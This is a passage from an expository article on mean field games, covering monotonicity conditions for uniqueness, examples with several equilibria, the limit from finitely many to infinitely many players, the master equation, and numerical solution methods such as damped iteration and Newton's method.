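∫ ( f(x,m₁) − f(x,m₂) ) ( m₁(x) − m₂(x) ) dx ≥ 0,

and likewise for g. Roughly, places that are more crowded under m₁ than under m₂ must on the whole also be more expensive under m₁. On the beach, where the cost is V(x) + m(x), the integral is ∫ (m₁ − m₂)² dx, which is positive unless the two distributions are the same.

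For a game in which people choose only once, the proof of uniqueness is short. Suppose m₁ and m₂ are both equilibria. People in the first equilibrium have chosen the cheapest spots given m₁, so their average cost is no higher than if they had spread themselves out as in m₂ while still facing the crowd m₁:

∫ f(x,m₁) m₁ dx ≤ ∫ f(x,m₁) m₂ dx.

The same holds with 1 and 2 exchanged. Adding the two inequalities shows that the integral in the monotonicity condition is at most zero. If the integral is positive whenever the two distributions differ, as in the beach example, then m₁ and m₂ must be equal.

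The proof for the full system keeps the same books over time. Let (u₁,m₁) and (u₂,m₂) be two solutions with the same initial distribution, and follow the quantity

I(t) = ∫ (u₁ − u₂)(m₁ − m₂) dx.

At time 0, m₁ and m₂ are equal, so I(0) = 0. At time T, u₁ and u₂ equal the final costs, so I(T) = ∫ (g(x,m₁) − g(x,m₂))(m₁ − m₂) dx, which is at least zero by monotonicity.

To see what happens in between, differentiate I and insert the two equations for each solution. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations contribute a noise term −(σ²/2) ∫ D²(u₁ − u₂)(m₁ − m₂) dx. The Fokker-Planck equations contribute the same term with a plus sign, after two integrations by parts, and the two cancel. The rest is

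I′(t) = −∫ (f(x,m₁) − f(x,m₂))(m₁ − m₂) dx − ∫ m₁ R₁₂ dx − ∫ m₂ R₂₁ dx,

where

R₁₂ = H(x,Du₂) − H(x,Du₁) − D_pH(x,Du₁)(Du₂ − Du₁),

and R₂₁ is the same with the indices exchanged. H is a maximum of straight lines in p and therefore convex, so its graph lies above its tangents and neither R can be negative. R₁₂ also has a practical meaning. It is the loss per unit of time to someone at x who lives in population 2 but steers as if in population 1. For H = p²/2 both losses equal (Du₁ − Du₂)²/2.

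Since I starts at zero, never rises, and does not end below zero, it must be zero throughout, and so must each term in I′. The two solutions therefore have the same velocities wherever there are people. The Fokker-Planck equation then gives m₁ = m₂, and with the same population the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation gives u₁ = u₂. This argument works for any horizon T.

This calculation needs u to be smooth enough to differentiate, which noise ensures. *On monotonicity conditions for Mean Field Games* (Graber and Mészáros, 2022) points out that without noise the condition typically still guarantees a single value function, but not a single equilibrium. For example, suppose everyone starts at 0, there is no noise, T = 1, effort costs a²/2, and the final cost is −|x|, so people want to end far from the start in either direction. The lowest possible cost is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, achieved by walking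 at speed 1 to the left or to the right. The costs do not depend on the crowd, so the integral in the monotonicity condition is zero and the condition holds. But any division of the population between left and right is an equilibrium.

The condition describes people who avoid crowds and excludes imitation. In the conformity example, the final cost is (q/2)(x − b)² with b = (1 − θ)A + θM. Two populations with means M₁ and M₂ give

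∫ (g(x,m₁) − g(x,m₂))(m₁ − m₂) dx = −qθ(M₁ − M₂)²,

so the condition holds only if θ is zero or negative. A negative θ describes contrarians, who aim past the target on the side away from everybody else. With two populations the requirement is stricter still. Bardi and Fischer (2017), in *On non-uniqueness and uniqueness of solutions in finite-horizon mean field games*, note that members of each population must dislike crowding, and that interactions within a population must cost more than those between the two.

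### Displacement monotonicity

With θ = 1/2 the conformity example violates the condition but has one equilibrium anyway, so Lasry-Lions monotonicity is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. Around 2019 Cardaliaguet and Porretta still knew of no other general criterion that works for every horizon. Since then several authors have developed one that allows a good deal of conformity. Gangbo, Mészáros and colleagues (2021), in *Mean Field Games Master Equations with Non-separable Hamiltonians and Displacement Monotonicity*, state it for the final cost as

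E [ ( Dg(X₁,m₁) − Dg(X₂,m₂) ) (X₁ − X₂) ] ≥ 0,

where X₁ and X₂ are any random positions with distributions m₁ and m₂, and Dg is the slope of g in x. They trace the idea to earlier work by Ahuja, who called an essentially equivalent condition weak monotonicity.

X₁ and X₂ can be read as the positions of the same person in two arrangements of the population. If the whole crowd moves from one arrangement to the other, the slope of each person's cost must on average increase in the direction in which that person moved. For the conformity example the left-hand side is

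q E[(X₁ − X₂)²] − qθ(M₁ − M₂)².

The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so this is at least q(1 − θ)(M₁ − M₂)², and the condition holds for every θ up to 1. It fails for θ above 1, since shifting everybody by the same distance gives a counterexample.

The uniqueness proof resembles the previous one but follows people instead of densities. Give each person the same starting point and the same jolts in both equilibria, and let pᵢ = Duᵢ(t,Xᵢ) be the slope that the person faces in equilibrium i. With H = p²/2, the average E[(X₁ − X₂)(p₁ − p₂)] starts at zero and changes at the rate

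−E[(p₁ − p₂)²] − E[(Df(X₁,m₁) − Df(X₂,m₂))(X₁ − X₂)].

If f satisfies the condition too, this rate is never positive. At time T the average equals the left-hand side of the condition on g, so it is at least zero. So p₁ = p₂ at all times, and everyone takes the same walk in both equilibria. This argument also works without noise.

Lasry-Lions monotonicity and displacement monotonicity differ in how they compare populations. Suppose that everybody stands at 0 in one arrangement and at 1 in another. Mixing the two arrangements equally puts half the people at 0 and half at 1, while moving everybody halfway puts them all at 1/2. In potential games, according to *Mean Field Games of Controls* (2022), Lasry-Lions monotonicity means that the potential is convex under mixing, and displacement monotonicity means that it is convex under moving. For complete conformity (θ = 1, q = 1), the potential is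 half the variance of the population. It is 0 in both arrangements and when everybody stands at 1/2, but 1/8 for the mixture, so it is not convex under mixing.

Neither condition implies the other. If the cost depends only on x, Lasry-Lions monotonicity holds trivially, but displacement monotonicity holds only if the cost is convex, as *Mean Field Games systems under displacement monotonicity* (2021) points out. More generally, Gangbo and colleagues prove that displacement monotonicity always forces the cost to be convex in x. This is because, when a tiny group moves and the rest of the crowd stays in place, displacement monotonicity reduces to a condition on each person's own cost. This seriously restricts models of buildings. In a corridor with an exit at each end, the distance to the nearest exit peaks in the middle, so a final cost based on it is not convex.

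Gangbo and colleagues show that adding a large enough multiple of x² makes any cost with bounded second derivatives displacement monotone. The condition can therefore hold even when people imitate each other, as long as they have strong enough reasons of their own to be in a particular place. It also covers games in which walking takes more effort in a dense crowd. Mészáros and Osborne note that, for costs based on averages over the crowd, uniqueness under Lasry-Lions monotonicity is known only if the cost of effort and the cost of the crowd are separate terms added together.

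### When both conditions fail

If θ is above 1, the point people aim for is b = M + (θ − 1)(M − A), which lies past the average on the side away from A. Everyone wants to outdo the others in leaving A behind, as with a fashion that has gone stale. The formula for the final mean from the last section becomes

M − A = (M₀ − A) / (1 − qT(θ − 1)).

With θ = 2, q = 1, A = 1 and M₀ = 0, the equilibrium mean ends at −0.5 for T = 1/3 and at −9 for T = 0.9. At T = 1 people cover half the distance to 2M − 1, so the final mean is always 0.5 below the forecast M, and there is no equilibrium. If M₀ were equal to A, every forecast would come true and there would be infinitely many equilibria. In general, existence or uniqueness fails when qT = 1/(θ − 1). The existence theorem does not apply, because the cost (q/2)(x − b)² has no upper limit.

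For longer horizons the linear equation again has exactly one solution, but in it people who start at 0 and want to get away from 1 walk past 1, because they all expect the others to. The mean ends at 11 when T = 1.1 and at 1.5 when T = 3. Repeated best replies do not converge to this solution. At T = 3, a forecast of 1.4 produces a mean of 1.35, which produces 1.275 when used as the next forecast, and the error grows by half at each step.

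| θ | People aim for | Lasry-Lions monotone | Displacement monotone | Equilibria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 0 | a point past A, away from the crowd | yes | yes | one |
| 0 | A | yes | yes | one |
| above 0, up to 1 | a point between A and the mean, or the mean itself | no | yes | one |
| above 1 | a point past the mean, away from A | no | no | one if qT < 1/(θ − 1); none or infinitely many at equality; one beyond |

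Repeated best replies can fail to converge even when the equilibrium is unique. For θ = −3 and qT = 1, both conditions hold, but each round multiplies the error by −1.5.

Short horizons typically rule out multiple equilibria. Bardi and Fischer prove, without assuming monotonicity, that there is at most one suitably regular solution if T is small enough, the Hamiltonian is smooth and the costs respond to the population at a limited rate. The same holds for any T if the response is weak enough. In both cases, changing the forecast changes the outcome too little for the new forecast to come true.

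Other conditions work at every horizon. Graber and Mészáros found two more and proved that none of the four implies another. One of the new conditions applies when the crowd enters the costs only through some summary, such as its mean. The fixed-point problem can then be posed for the summary instead of the whole distribution, as with M in the conformity example. They expect more conditions to be found.

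Mou and Zhang (2022), in *Mean Field Game Master Equations with Anti-monotonicity Conditions*, found a condition that points in the opposite direction to the usual monotonicity conditions. Games that satisfy it can violate both Lasry-Lions and displacement monotonicity, yet their master equation (the single equation for the value as a function of time, own state and the whole distribution) has a solution over any time horizon. Violating both conditions is not enough in itself, as the case θ > 1 shows.

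For games in which agents respond to what others do, the corresponding Lasry-Lions condition compares joint distributions of states and controls. The cost (k/2)(a − ā)² for being out of step violates this condition, since the integral equals −k(ā₁ − ā₂)². The walkers in the last section who matched each other's pace still had only one equilibrium. *The global well-posedness for master equations of mean field games of controls* (2026) develops versions of both monotonicity conditions for such games, including a Lasry-Lions condition that seems weaker than the earlier one.

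### A game with three equilibria

Bardi and Fischer give an example that can be solved by hand. People move along a line at a speed of at most 1. Each person chooses a velocity a to minimize the sum of an effort term, c₀a² per unit of time, and a final term, −Mx, where x is the person's position at time T and M is the population's mean position at that time. If the crowd ends up on the right, it is therefore better to be on the right too. Someone who expects the final mean M walks at the constant velocity M/(2c₀), or at speed 1 in the same direction if that velocity would exceed the limit. M is an equilibrium if the initial mean plus T times this velocity equals M.

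Suppose the population starts with mean 0. If T is below 2c₀, the only equilibrium is M = 0, in which everyone stays put apart from the jolts. At T = 2c₀, any M between −2c₀ and 2c₀ is an equilibrium. If T is above 2c₀, there are three equilibria: everyone goes left at full speed, everyone goes right at full speed, or everyone stays put. In the conformity example with θ > 1, the outcome was a straight line as a function of the forecast and could cross the diagonal only once. Here the speed limit flattens the line at both ends, so it can cross three times.

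Starting off-centre does not necessarily remove the ambiguity. With c₀ = 1/2 and T = 2 the equilibria are:

| Mean at the start | Possible means at the end |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | −2, 0, 2 |
| 0.5 | −1.5, −0.5, 2.5 |
| 1 | −1, 3 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 |

None of this depends on σ, because independent jolts average out and leave the mean unchanged. Without an effort cost, there are three equilibria however short the horizon. If players expect even a slight tilt to one side, they all move that way at full speed. The Hamiltonian in this case is |p|, and Bardi and Fischer suspect that its kink at zero is why the short-horizon theorem fails.

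### Choosing among equilibria

The lowest cost does not always determine which equilibrium occurs. In the game above, with c₀ = 1/2, T = 2 and a starting mean of 0, the average cost per person is −3 if the crowd goes left or right and 0 if it stays put. The left and right equilibria tie for the lowest cost, and nothing in the equations makes people coordinate on either one.

In *Selection of equilibria in a linear quadratic mean-field game*, Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom (2018) compared three ways of choosing an equilibrium in a related game with quadratic costs and three equilibria, labelled −1, 0 and 1. At the end, people want to be near a point on the same side of 0 as the population's mean. Until then, they are penalized for being away from 0, where they start.

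- Choosing the lowest cost gives 0, since nobody has to go anywhere.
- Adding common noise makes the equilibrium unique. As the common noise shrinks to nothing, the result tends to −1 or 1, each with probability 1/2.
- Solving the game for N players and letting N grow also gives −1 or 1, each with probability 1/2.

The last two methods agree because the independent noise of N players does not average out completely. It leaves a common shift of order 1/√N, which is enough to move the population away from 0. The odds are even because the population mean starts exactly at the tipping point. If it starts on either side, both methods select a single equilibrium.

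The result covers one family of games in which a single number describes the equilibrium. Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom expect the problem to be much harder when more than one number is needed. *Selection by vanishing common noise for potential finite state mean field games* (2020) applies the method of shrinking common noise to potential games with finitely many states.

Part of the ambiguity may also come from assuming infinitely many players. Gomes, Mohr and Souza showed that continuous-time games with finitely many states and players have only one equilibrium in which each player responds to everyone's current positions, even without monotonicity. In *Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discrete Finite-Player and Mean-Field Games*, Höfer, Soner and Yılmaz (2025) prove the same in discrete time if the time steps are short enough. For the mean-field version, they can prove uniqueness only over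 short horizons.

### Prediction with several equilibria

When a model has three equilibria, the starting distribution and the costs do not determine which one occurs. That also depends on what people expect each other to do. In Bardi and Fischer's game, a widely believed announcement that the crowd will go right would come true, and so would an announcement that it will go left. A correct forecast of this kind would therefore be weak evidence that the forecaster had the costs right.

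Having several equilibria also makes it risky to predict the effect of a change. With c₀ = 1/2 and T = 2, suppose the population starts with mean 0.9 and goes left, ending with mean −1.1. If the starting mean were 1.1 instead, the equilibria on the left would no longer exist and the final mean would be 3.1. A shift of 0.2 in the starting mean would therefore move the final mean by 4.2. Someone who had fitted the model only to small changes that did not cross the threshold between these starting means would have seen the final mean move one for one with the starting mean, and would have had no warning of the jump.

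Multiple equilibria also make it hard to infer costs from observed behaviour. If a crowd goes left one day and right the next, the costs may have changed, or the same costs may have supported both outcomes. A program that returns one equilibrium does not show whether others exist, so it is worth running it from several initial forecasts. This is unnecessary when one of the monotonicity conditions holds, together with the smoothness that its proof needs. When none is known to hold, as in the exit model of Mazanti and colleagues, the equilibrium may still be unique, but the modeller can only assume so.

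## From finitely many players to infinitely many

For a real crowd with N members, the mean-field approximation could fail in two ways. When everyone follows the mean-field plan, one person might do noticeably better by deviating from it. Or the equilibria of the N-player game might not resemble the mean-field equilibrium. Mathematicians ruled out the first failure early on but have only partly ruled out the second.

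### Everybody uses the mean-field plan

Suppose each of N people follows the plan a*(t,x) from the mean-field system. These plans form an ε-Nash equilibrium if nobody can lower their expected cost by more than ε by switching to another plan while the others keep theirs. Cardaliaguet and Porretta prove that ε goes to zero as N grows.

1. The plan depends only on the time and a person's own position, and the jolts are independent, so the N people move independently. By the law of large numbers, the distribution of the others stays close to m.
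2. If one person switches, the others carry on as before, because their plans do not refer to that person. The switcher therefore still faces a crowd close to m.
3. Against exactly m, no plan beats a*. The possible gain is therefore at most the error from replacing the real crowd by m, counted once for the old plan and once for the new one.

If the crowd also affects how people move, one player's switch disturbs each of the other players by an amount of order 1/N, and the argument still works.

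To calculate the gain in the conformity example, let q = T = A = σ = 1 and θ = 1/2, and let everyone start at 0 and compare themselves with the mean of the others. The plan is to aim for 2/3. The others' final mean is 1/3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.71/√(N − 1), which is 0.07 for 101 people. Someone who sees only their own position cannot improve on the plan, because the deviations of the others' mean above and below 1/3 cancel on average. Someone who watches everybody can adjust as the others' mean drifts, which lowers their cost by 1/(64(N − 1)). This is 0.016 out of a total cost of about 0.5 for two people, and 0.00016 for 101 people.

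This gain shrinks like 1/N because the cost is quadratic. In general, Cardaliaguet and Porretta's bound for agents on a line shrinks like 1/√N, the usual rate for sampling errors. The bound is weaker when the state has many dimensions and the costs depend on the whole shape of the distribution, because a sample then covers the space poorly. A thousand evenly spread points lie 0.001 apart on a unit interval, about 0.1 apart in a unit cube, and about 0.5 apart in a ten-dimensional unit cube. Costs that depend only on averages over the crowd keep the 1/√N rate.

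Cardaliaguet calls this kind of result rather "cheap". It shows that N people who already use the plan have little reason to abandon it, but not that they would come to use it. The N-player game may also have other equilibria.

### When players react to one another

Whether the equilibria of the N-player game approach the mean-field one depends on what the players can see. In an open-loop equilibrium, each player decides in advance how to respond to the random jolts, and nobody reacts if another player deviates. Fischer and Lacker showed that every limit of such equilibria is a mean-field equilibrium, if the definition of equilibrium allows some extra randomness. This is plausible because nobody in the mean-field game reacts to a single individual either.

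At the other extreme, players may remember all past play and punish anyone who deviates. Cardaliaguet and Porretta point out that convergence cannot be expected in this case. Threats can sustain outcomes in the N-player game that have no counterpart in the mean-field game, where one person's deviation does not change m. They add that such threats are often unconvincing, because the punishers hurt themselves too.

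The most interesting case is the closed-loop equilibrium, in which each player's control depends on the current positions of all the players. A player who steps to the right then changes what the others do, and chooses the step with this in mind. If all the others' controls depended strongly on player 1's position, player 1 could move the whole crowd, however large N is. Ruling this out directly would require showing that each value function v_i changes only by an amount of order 1/N when one other player moves, but nobody had such bounds that held for all N.

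Cardaliaguet and colleagues first constructed the limit, a function U(t,x,m) that gives an agent's lowest cost when the population has distribution m. They then substituted it into the N-player equations, using x_i for x and the distribution of the other players for m. The result satisfies each equation up to an error of order 1/N. Because of the noise, such a near-solution must lie close to the true solution v_i, and the difference between v_i and U, averaged over the players, is at most a constant divided by N. The equilibrium paths are also close to the paths players would take if they used U. In the limit, then, players who observe every individual need to know only the distribution of the others.

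The proof requires U to be smooth. With smooth costs and Lasry-Lions monotonicity, U is smooth for every horizon. Without monotonicity, it is smooth for short horizons. The convergence argument itself does not use monotonicity.

### The master equation

The value function u(t,x) of the mean-field system gives an agent's cost along one path of the population. U(t,x,m) gives it for every distribution that the population might have at time t, assuming that everybody plays the equilibrium from then on. The two are connected by

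U(t₀, x, m₀) = u(t₀, x),

where (u,m) solves the mean-field system from time t₀ with initial distribution m₀. This defines U wherever the system has exactly one solution.

In the conformity example, with the same numbers as before, write τ = T − t for the time left and M_t for the current mean. The formulas for the equilibrium give

U(t,x,m) = (x − b)² / (2(1 + τ)) + (σ²/2) ln(1 + τ), with b = (1 + τ + M_t)/(2 + τ).

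At the start τ = 1 and M_t = 0, so b = 2/3, as before. Halfway through, the equilibrium mean is 1/6 and people still aim for 2/3. But if an unexpected gust of wind has shifted the whole crowd to a mean of 1/2, the formula gives b = 0.8. The original u does not give this value, because it was calculated for a crowd without a gust. Cardaliaguet notes that a plan of this kind is also more robust to errors in calculating m.

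An equation for U needs a derivative with respect to m. Suppose everyone in the population moves a little, a person at y by hφ(y), where h is small. The derivative D_mU(t,x,m,y) is the function for which U changes by approximately

h ∫ D_mU(t,x,m,y) φ(y) m(y) dy.

D_mU measures how much a small move by the people at y changes the cost U to an agent at x. With N people, moving one person at y by h changes U by about hD_mU/N, which is the weak dependence that the N-player proof needs. In the conformity example at the start, D_mU is 1/9 for an agent at 0, whatever y is. If everyone else starts 0.09 further to the right, this agent's cost rises by about 0.01, because the others will end up further away.

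The equation now follows from u(t,x) = U(t,x,m(t)). As time passes, u changes directly through t and indirectly because the population moves. People at y move at velocity −D_pH(y, D_xU), and the jolts spread them out. Adding both effects and inserting them into the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation gives the master equation, which Lions introduced in his lectures at the Collège de France:

−∂ₜU − (σ²/2) D²ₓU + H(x, D_xU) − (σ²/2) ∫ ∂_y D_mU(t,x,m,y) m(y) dy + ∫ D_mU(t,x,m,y) D_pH(y, D_xU(t,y,m)) m(y) dy = f(x,m),

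with U(T,x,m) = g(x,m). The terms without integrals are the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, and the integrals do the work of the Fokker-Planck equation. A single equation replaces two, but its unknown now depends on a whole distribution. If the agents have only finitely many possible states, m is a short list of shares and the master equation is an ordinary system of partial differential equations.

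### Shocks that hit everybody

Common noise, such as a change in the weather, affects the whole crowd and does not average out over the population, so nobody can predict the exact path of m.

Cardaliaguet and Porretta explain the consequences with a single shock that agents learn about at half-time. In the conformity example, let the target be 0 or 2, with equal probability, and set σ = 0. Until half-time people walk as if the target were at 1, and they reach 1/6. After that there are two possible games:

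| Target | Point aimed for | Final mean | Remaining cost just after the news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 1.27 | 0.53 | 0.403 |

Just before the news, the expected remaining cost is the average of the last column, 0.203. The value function therefore jumps at half-time, and the jump is zero on average. To plan the first half, people need the value of both games from any position the crowd might reach, and U gives these values.

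With continuous common noise, the state follows dX = a dt + σ dW + σ₀ dW⁰, where W⁰ is the same for everyone. Common shocks now arrive at every instant, so both m and u become random. The mean-field system becomes stochastic and gains a third unknown, which prevents plans from depending on future shocks. Cardaliaguet and colleagues used this system to construct U. The master equation gains terms with second derivatives in m but remains deterministic. In the conformity example these terms add only a function of time, so people still aim for b, calculated from the crowd's current position.

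### Several mean-field equilibria

The construction of U fails when the mean-field equilibrium is not unique. Lacker's *On the convergence of closed-loop Nash equilibria to the mean field game* (2018) proves convergence without requiring uniqueness. It assumes noise for every player, bounded and continuous costs, and some convexity. Under these conditions, every limit of closed-loop N-player equilibria is what Lacker calls a weak mean-field equilibrium, in which the distribution may be random even though the model has no common noise. Agents respond optimally to this distribution as it unfolds, and at each time it matches the distribution of the representative agent, given the population's behavior up to then.

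The simplest weak equilibria are lotteries over ordinary ones, but there are others. In Bardi and Fischer's game from the last section, with c₀ = 1/2, T = 2 and a starting mean of 0, the mean ends at −2, 0 or 2 in the ordinary equilibria. In another weak equilibrium, everyone waits until time 0.5, and the crowd then goes left or right at full speed with equal probability. Before time 0.5 the expected final mean is 0, so nobody has a reason to move early. Afterwards everyone has a reason to go with the crowd, and the mean ends at −1.5 or 1.5.

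Lacker's proof had to allow for players who might move the whole crowd. He showed that there cannot be many of them at once, though some may exist. Because of the noise, a change in player k's plan only multiplies the probability of each outcome by some factor, without making new outcomes possible. The noises are independent, so the average of these factors over all N players differs from 1 by only about 1/√N. On average over the players, a deviation therefore hardly changes the distribution of the crowd. *Closed-loop convergence for mean field games with common noise* (2021) extends this work to games with common noise.

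In the other direction, Lacker proved that every ordinary mean-field equilibrium is the limit of approximate N-player equilibria. He left open whether the same holds for weak equilibria. *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games* (Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues, 2018) gives an example, with agents that have only two possible states, in which some mean-field equilibria are not limits of exact N-player equilibria.

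A game of this kind can be solved by hand. Each person is in state −1 or 1 and chooses a rate a of switching, which costs a²/2 per unit of time. At time T = 1 everyone pays −xM, where x is their own state and M the population's mean state, so it is better to be in the majority. At the start, 55 per cent of people are in state 1. If the crowd ends up mostly in state 1, the mean-field system reduces to (1 − M)(1 + M)² = 0.9, and the opposite case gives a similar equation with two solutions. So there are three equilibria:

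| Final mean M | Share ending in state 1 | Average cost | Average effort − M²/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.68 | 84% | −0.32 | −0.084 |
| −0.11 | 44% | 0.00 | 0.005 |
| −0.53 | 23% | −0.15 | −0.009 |

The last column is the potential of the game. Cecchin and colleagues proved that the only closed-loop equilibrium of the N-player game converges to the minimiser of the potential as N grows. Here the minimiser is the first row, in which the initial majority grows. The other two rows require people to expect the majority to reverse. They are equilibria in the limit because people there react only to a forecast, not to the current numbers.

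The solution of the master equation has a jump in this game. When the starting share in state 1 rises past one half, the expected cost to a person in state 1 drops from 0.15 to −0.62. The value functions of the N players converge to the entropy solution, a type of solution also used for gas flow with shock waves. Cardaliaguet and Porretta wrote that, for general games, almost nothing was known about how to define discontinuous solutions of the master equation.

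Some of these difficulties disappear in the discrete-time games of Höfer and colleagues. The equilibria are Markov perfect, meaning that each plan depends only on the players' current positions and is optimal whatever those positions are. The master equation then gives the value at one step from the value at the next, without any derivatives, so it still makes sense when the solution is not smooth. Höfer and colleagues prove, without assuming monotonicity, that the N-player equilibria converge to the mean-field one, but only if both the time steps and the horizon are short.

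### Small groups, dominant players and networks

The guarantees above contain constants that depend on the game, so no single number of players is large enough for all games. Games near a tipping point need more players. If 100 people play the two-state game and each starts in state 1 with probability 0.55, state 1 starts in the minority in about 13 per cent of cases, and the crowd will then probably move towards state 2. With 1,000 people, state 1 starts in the minority in less than one case in a thousand.

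No number of players makes the mean-field approximation accurate if one of them keeps its influence as N grows. Suppose people in the conformity example want to be near a celebrity instead of the average. If the celebrity moves by 1, everyone's aim moves by 1/2 and the final mean by 1/4, in a crowd of any size. The celebrity cannot treat m as given when choosing where to go, and any randomness in the celebrity's movements is common noise for everyone else. *An overview of some extensions of mean field games beyond perfect homogeneity* (Laurière, 2025) describes two kinds of model for this situation. In a major-minor game, the large player and the crowd respond to each other. In a Stackelberg game, the large player commits to a plan first, knowing how the crowd will respond, as a health authority might.

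The standard theory also assumes what Laurière calls homogeneity and anonymity: all players have the same costs and law of motion, and each responds to the others only through their overall distribution. Players may start in different states, and a trait such as age can be made part of the state. With a few distinct groups, it is often simpler to give each its own value function and distribution, so K groups give K pairs of equations coupled through the costs.

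For example, suppose the conformity crowd consists of two equal groups with targets 0 and 1. If people care only about the mean of their own group, the groups end at 0 and 0.33. If everyone cares about the mean of the whole crowd, the groups end at 0.04 and 0.29, which narrows the gap from 0.33 to 0.25.

In a network, each person may have different neighbours. A graphon game describes a very large network by a function W(r,s), the strength of the connection between people with labels r and s, where the labels run from 0 to 1. A person with label r responds to an average over the others, weighted by W(r,s). Each label has its own value function and distribution. If W takes only a few values, arranged in blocks, the game reduces to one with several groups.

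This works well if each person has many neighbours, because the law of large numbers then applies to each neighbourhood. In the conformity example, the mean final position of 400 neighbours has a standard deviation of about 0.035. With four neighbours it is 0.35, as large as the average distance people walk. Someone with four neighbours therefore needs to know where they are going, even if the network has a million members.

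## Computing an equilibrium

The conformity example has a formula for its equilibrium, but most mean-field games have none, so modellers compute approximate solutions. They cannot use the usual method for equations that describe change over time, which is to step forward from the present state as a weather model does. The problem gives u only at time T, and stepping the equation for u forward from a guess would magnify rounding errors.

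A computer therefore has to find u and m at all times together, so time acts like an extra dimension of space (Nakamura and Saito, 2026, *On the convergence rates of generalized conditional gradient method*). A square room with 200 grid points along each side and 100 time steps gives 8,080,000 unknowns (Laurière and Shi, 2026, *Picard-Based Acceleration of Newton Continuation for Mean Field Game PDE Systems*).

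### Plain iteration

The simplest algorithm is the repeated best reply from the conformity example. It solves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation backward against a guessed path m, solves the Fokker-Planck equation forward under the resulting plan, and takes the outcome as the next guess until it no longer changes. A computer can solve each equation by stepping through time. The method, also called Picard iteration, converges from any starting guess if the map from forecasts to outcomes is a contraction, which means that the outcomes of any two forecasts are closer together than the forecasts by at least a fixed factor. Guo and Laurière's monograph *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (November 2026) notes that this typically requires a short horizon or weak interactions.

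Otherwise the iteration can swing back and forth. Take the contrarians from the conformity example, with θ = −3, q = T = A = 1 and M₀ = 0, whose only equilibrium has a final mean of 0.8. If they expect the crowd to stay at 0, they aim for 4 and end up at 2. If they expect 2, they aim for −2 and end up at −1. Everyone responds fully and at the same time to the last forecast, so each correction overshoots by more than the one before.

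### Averaging the forecasts

Damping replaces only part of the old forecast:

new forecast = (1 − α) × old forecast + α × outcome,

with a weight α between 0 and 1. Fictitious play uses the weight 1/(k + 1) in round k, counting from zero, so that agents respond to the average of all past distributions.

| Round | Plain iteration | Damping, α = 0.2 | Fictitious play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
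| 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −3.25 | 0.75 | 0.781 |
| 5 | 6.875 | 0.775 | 0.791 |

Plain iteration multiplies the error by −1.5 in each round here. Damped iteration multiplies it by 1 − 2.5α, so it converges for any α below 0.8. Guo and Laurière generalize this to games with finitely many states. Suppose that changing the forecast by some amount changes the forecast minus the outcome in the same direction, by at least c times and at most C times that amount. Then damped iteration converges at a geometric rate for every α up to 1 that is below 2c/C². For the contrarians, c and C are both 2.5, which again gives a limit of 0.8.

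Damping cannot help if agents amplify the forecast. With θ = 2 and T = 3, plain iteration multiplies the error by 1.5 in each round, and damped iteration multiplies it by 1 + α/2, which is above 1 for every positive α. Fictitious play also diverges, but more slowly.

George Brown proposed fictitious play for ordinary games in 1951. Pierre Cardaliaguet and Saeed Hadikhanloo adapted it to mean-field games in 2017 and proved that it converges for potential games. In 2020 Perrin and colleagues proved that a continuous-time version converges under Lasry-Lions monotonicity.

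Fictitious play, unlike plain iteration, can naturally be interpreted as a description of how people behave. The same crowd plays the same game every day, and each person responds to the average of what they have seen so far. Meynard (2026), in *Learning controls in mean field games*, studies a variant in which people average the actions of others instead of their positions. The two averages can differ a lot. If everyone goes left on Monday and right on Tuesday at the same speed, the average distribution has half the crowd on each side, but the average action is to stand still.

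Meynard proves that averaging actions leads to an equilibrium in potential games, without assuming monotonicity. The proof allows common noise and covers games in which agents respond to others' actions. However, each agent's cost must be convex in their own position, which rules out the corridor with an exit at each end. Meynard does not know whether this restriction is necessary.

### Finite differences and Newton's method

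Every method above requires solving a differential equation on a computer. The standard way to do this is a finite-difference scheme that Yves Achdou and Italo Capuzzo-Dolcetta published in 2010. It replaces space with a grid of points a distance h apart, and slopes with differences between the values at neighbouring points.

One can read the scheme as a game in which agents hop between grid points. If u falls by 0.002 over a distance of h = 0.01 to the right, its slope is −0.2. With H = p²/2, agents there drift right at speed 0.2, which means 20 hops to the right per unit of time. The random jolts add hops in both directions, each at the rate σ²/(2h²). The equation for m uses the same hopping rates. Agents who leave one point always arrive at another, so the total population stays at 1 and the density never becomes negative. Later work proved that the scheme's solutions approach those of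 the continuous system as the grid becomes finer.

Newton's method solves for u and m on this grid together. It replaces both equations with their linear approximations around the current guess, solves the linear system for a correction at all points and times, and repeats. It converges very fast close to a solution, because the error after each step is proportional to the square of the error before it. It may not converge from a poor first guess, and a good guess is harder to find when the noise is small. The usual remedy, called continuation, is to solve the problem with a lot of noise first, then reduce the noise in stages, using each solution as the next starting point.

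Laurière and Shi compared Newton's method with damped Picard iteration on the same grids. In a one-dimensional test with a known solution, Picard iteration solved many small systems with 201 unknowns each and finished in 14.6 seconds. Newton's method solved systems with 80,802 unknowns and took 2,008 seconds. Most of that time went into failed attempts to reduce the noise, some of which a less crude schedule would have avoided. The successful attempts alone took 253 seconds.

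In a harder test, a crowd had to cross a corridor with a barrier in the middle that closed abruptly and reopened later. This time Newton's method was faster, taking 7.6 seconds. Iteration failed with α = 0.3, and with α = 0.1 it converged in 141 rounds and 25.7 seconds.

Which method is better also depends on how people perceive the crowd. If the cost at a point depends on the density there, most entries of Newton's linear system are zero. If it depends on an average over the neighbourhood, every point affects every other. For a room with 200 by 200 points and 20 time steps, one quarter of the matrix would take more than 250 gigabytes of memory. Picard iteration does not build this matrix. Laurière and Shi also combine the two methods. As they reduce the noise, they use Picard iteration until it stops converging, then switch to Newton's method. This reduced the total computation in a two-dimensional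 test.

In *Newton Methods for Mean Field Games*, Carlini and Zorkot (2025) linearise the differential equations before putting them on a grid, which makes the discretisation simpler with about the same accuracy and amount of computation. For small noise they add a line search, which shortens a Newton step when the full step would overshoot.

### Minimising a potential

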